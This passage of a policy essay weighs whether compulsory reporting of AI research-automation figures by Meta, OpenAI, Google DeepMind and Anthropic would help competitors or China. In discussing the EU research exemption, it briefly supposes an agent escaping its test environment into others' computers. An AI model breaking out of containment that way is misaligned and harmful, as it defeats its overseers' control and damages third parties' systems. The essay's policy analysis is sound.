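Refusing therefore spares Meta some routine disclosure, but the Commission can still obtain its secrets. Refusing may even lead to closer scrutiny, since a company with its own approach has to justify its compliance from scratch, as the law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. If secrecy had been Meta's main concern, staying out of the Code would have been a poor way to protect it.

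Meta has kept pressing for changes to the law. In March 2026, Meta (2026) told the Commission that regulatory uncertainty had delayed its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months. A June entry in the German lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026), shows that Meta wanted the Code, the accompanying guidelines and the transparency templates revised. At the end of August, after enforcement had begun, it was still calling for a pause in implementing the Act, according to Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026).

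### The research exemption

The AI Act's exemptions for unreleased models may give a developer a better way to keep its research automation private than refusing to sign the code. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer can therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over internal tests of an unreleased model, or over the work that model does for the company's researchers.

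The argument is stronger for a model that the company never releases than for one on its way to market. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's life cycle starts with its main training run. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer would find it harder to rely on if an agent escaped its test environment and got into someone else's computers.

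It is less clear whether the duties cover models used only internally. A recital to the Act, which guides how courts read it, says the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might argue that a model which writes training environments is an internal tool. The Commission could answer that the environments are essential to the next model, which the company will sell. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a developer in Europe could plausibly decline to report the gap between its best internal model and its best released one, which is one of Toner and colleagues' indicators.

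## Would disclosure help rivals at home or abroad?

In their joint letter in California, the trade groups warned that foreign adversaries could steal the state's file of risk summaries. A stronger argument also applies to reports that nobody steals.

AI research is expensive partly because many ideas fail, so a report can save rivals money even if it doesn't describe a method. Suppose a leading developer reports that AI-designed experiments used 5% of its experimental compute in the spring and 40% in the autumn. Competitors would learn that the developer now trusts its models to design experiments, and they could start building a similar system without first spending months finding out whether the idea works.

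A report could also reveal how far ahead a company is, or how much compute it has, which would help a competitor decide when to release its next model and whether it can afford to keep up. A company that has fallen behind could use the leader's figures to raise money. If the leader's AI does a third of the leader's research, for example, that would be a good reason to ask investors for several billion dollars for chips. The company's researchers would learn nothing from the figures, but money for compute may be what the company lacks most.

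Even someone who doesn't care about the companies' profits could object to disclosure. AI research is becoming partly self-reinforcing, and if better models help build the next ones faster, a hint that saves a rival three months now could save it more later. A closer race might also push every company to spend less on safety. The companies that guard their research most closely may be the ones that take safety most seriously, in which case a disclosure rule would hurt the careful companies most.

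How much this matters depends on the size of the speed-up. The leading companies are already racing about as hard as they can, and investors and engineers in the industry roughly know what is going on. A report might therefore mostly give legislators and the public information that insiders already have. That seems true of the general trend, but less so of particular numbers, such as how a company divides its compute.

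### The argument about China

Helen Toner, the lead author of *When AI Builds AI*, discussed foreign competition in 2025 House subcommittee testimony published by CSET. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said the US government has a critical national security interest in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies and another in understanding and monitoring the technology they are building. She said the government can pursue both at once.

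The testimony partly supports the industry, because it treats a leaked secret as a loss to the country as well as to the company. But it also weakens the argument that national security justifies telling the government nothing. Toner's two aims fit together well if companies report in confidence to an agency that can protect the files. They are harder to reconcile if companies publish, since Chinese developers could read the disclosures too. A common rule would at least let American developers learn about each other, but Chinese developers would see the same figures without having to disclose their own.

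How much rivals would gain from disclosure depends on what they can already find out. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress, but Soviet spies infiltrated the project. A state that can break into a frontier developer would presumably take the code, training methods and model weights before quarterly percentages. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese companies' AI research, and Chinese agencies are probably at least as interested in American companies.

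People outside the industry also accept that the United States could lose its lead by being open. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, considers a proposal for the United States and China to let each other see all AI research, including training code and architecture designs. She finds the idea attractive but concedes that it would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and make the United States give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China". Reports on automation would contain no code or designs, so they would put much less of that lead at risk.

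### What OpenAI's figures give away

OpenAI has published enough about its own automation to test the argument that disclosure would help rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measured how much work the company's coding agents were doing for its researchers and how unevenly the agents performed. The table takes some of the main figures from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

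| OpenAI's figure | What a rival could infer | What it could not copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March | Delegating half a morning's work is starting to pay off | The models, and the researchers' sense of what to delegate |
| 79% success at monitoring training runs | Monitoring is a good place to start using agents | OpenAI's internal tools and its records of past runs |
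| 25% success at writing code that serves models | This work still needs human engineers, and OpenAI may be hiring them | The engineers' expertise |
| $2,400 of AI a day for the median researcher, at list prices | Roughly what it costs to keep up | The money, and early access to OpenAI's models |

The 46% figure doesn't show whether the improvement came from stronger models or from researchers learning what to delegate, because the tasks they delegated changed over the period. A rival would want to know which, since it would have to build a better model in the first case and train its staff in the second.

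The $2,400 figure is more useful. Over 250 working days it comes to $600,000, so a rival could estimate that 1,000 researchers would use about $600 million worth of AI a year. This is probably too low for OpenAI itself, because the heaviest users, at up to $23,000 a day, pull the average above the median. It would also be a poor guide to costs, since OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers. A rival that is behind could still show investors a figure like this.

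But the laggard would still have to raise the money. Writing in The Rundown AI about OpenAI's earlier figures, Mink suggests that leading companies may owe their advantage to early access to powerful models and budgets large enough to use them at scale. Rivals would not find it easier to get either one just because a company had described it.

The most suggestive detail may be a comment from OpenAI's staff that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, they had credited humans with the ideas that OpenAI sampled. Competitors would value the insights but learn nothing about them from the comment. They do learn that agents can now help with pretraining ideas, which is the kind of hint that advocates of secrecy warn about.

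Percentages can also reveal more than a company states. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, published in September, describes how the company restricted its Astra model in August after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

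OpenAI's text does not give the split of computing power between Astra-class and other models before the restrictions, but a reader can work it out. If Astra-class models had 100 units, they lost 59.2. The other models gained 85% of that, or about 50 units. That gain was 17.2% of what they had before, so they started with about 290. Astra-class models had therefore been getting roughly a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. The disclosure covers one unusual week and leaves out the total number of chips, so it probably did little harm. But a regulator that collected several such figures every quarter would have to check what a competitor could calculate by combining them.

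### Why voluntary publication doesn't settle the question

One of the leading developers publishes so much about research automation that it is hard to argue that all such information is too sensitive to publish. OpenAI's November report also has sections on where researchers spend their time and on the cost of agents relative to human labor, which resemble two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. In September, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

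But in the same passage, OpenAI said it would balance openness against the need to protect proprietary information, and it decides how to strike that balance. A company will tend to publish the figures that harm it least. Some may even help it, since a company that seems to be ahead attracts staff and investors. OpenAI may also have had political reasons. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Compulsory reporting would cover figures that OpenAI has left out, and its willingness to publish some figures is weak evidence that disclosing the omitted ones would be harmless.

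Google DeepMind's October disclosures could lead a rival to change its strategy. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. A competitor might conclude that it should spend on chips before agents, and would benefit if that conclusion were correct.

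Google DeepMind's share of code changes is not comparable with OpenAI's share of delegated tasks, and Anthropic uses a third measure. The Rundown AI reported that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure depends partly on ratings that Claude itself produced. Because the three companies use different measures, rivals and legislators can't easily tell who is ahead.

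Anthropic's behavior is better evidence for the secrecy argument than the trade groups' letters. The company supported SB 53 and gave METR extensive access to private data to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has an interest in keeping its advantages, but the redactions still deserve some weight, because a company that invites outside scrutiny apparently believes that detailed evidence about automation would help its competitors.

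Some of the information withheld from the public would have been of little use to a competitor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic produced in August. In the public version, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A rival would hardly change its plans on learning that the speed-up might be slightly more than twofold, but a legislator deciding how urgently to act might want to know about the uncertainty.

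### Should companies have to publish?

IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical concerns "manageable". It argues that most frontier developers in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures, such as how performance improves with more compute, so publishing them for the industry as a whole would not shift the balance between companies or countries. It also argues that the public interest in figures about a particular company's automation outweighs their commercial sensitivity.

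The first reason is plausible for the handful of companies at the frontier, but it doesn't cover those just behind them. IFP itself points out that outsiders understand little about how scaling up reinforcement learning improves models. A second-tier developer might learn a good deal from the measures that IFP wants companies to publish, which include the best way to divide compute between stages of training. The second reason is that disclosure is worthwhile even though it may put a company at some disadvantage. That could well be true, but it won't reassure the company.

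IFP makes an exception for some specific information about cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge. This is sensible, but usually only the developer will know whether it has made a breakthrough, so it would have to apply the exception itself.

IFP advises against any legal requirement to disclose automation data. It wants companies to share the data voluntarily, encouraged by their employees and industry bodies. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the documents that specify how a model should behave. OpenAI is asking for a stricter rule on public tracking of automation than IFP is.

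Voluntary disclosure has not been very dependable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and their effects. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the models' impact. Competition could explain why they withhold information about data and compute, but a model's effect on the economy is hardly a trade secret.

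The fall in the average score overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers revised the indicators and scored some secretive companies, including xAI, for the first time. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report. But some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the highest scorers.

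IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, and openness may help more in winning those customers than in competing to build the most capable model. Wan and colleagues found that the five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a high one. The index predates OpenAI's reports on automation, which are a real improvement, but OpenAI is free to stop publishing them if the figures become embarrassing or more useful to a competitor.

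### Publication, confidential filing and industry totals

Publication certainly gives rivals the information, but the company knows exactly what it has released and can limit the damage, for example by publishing late. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. If the two reports measured the same thing, usage roughly quadrupled in about two months, so a figure released half a year late would reveal little about the current budget. The delay would also leave the public with little warning of a sudden acceleration.

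A confidential filing is much less likely to reach a competitor than a public one, but its theft could do more harm, because the thief would get more detail and several companies' figures at once. An American company would take a serious legal risk by stealing the quarterly filings that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, so the main danger is a foreign intelligence service. Such services already target the developers, so the extra risk comes from giving them one more place to break into, possibly with weaker security. An agency could reduce the harm from a theft by collecting only ratios and leaving the underlying records with the companies.

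Publishing only industry totals protects companies from each other better than it protects the country from foreign rivals. If enough developers report, an average conceals which of them is ahead and by how much. But a foreign government may care less about which American company leads than about how far American companies have automated AI research, which the average would show quite well. An agency worried mainly about China might therefore prefer to keep even the totals confidential, or to publish them late.

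Outside evaluators can also read the evidence and publish only their conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 15, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are useful to a regulator but give a rival almost nothing to build on.

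Limiting who can see the material also means that fewer people can examine the reasoning. Cotra describes an earlier METR report on several companies, each of which could redact what it had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all of the material. When they could talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up.

There is little evidence yet on how often required reports help competitors, because SB 53 and the European Commission's enforcement powers are new. A company that learned something valuable from a rival's safety report would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

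According to IFP, OpenAI voluntarily published detailed information on GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google did the same with detailed scaling laws in 2022. Other developers built on both. Those papers explained a good deal about how to build a large model, which a rival could not learn from knowing what share of tasks OpenAI's agents complete.
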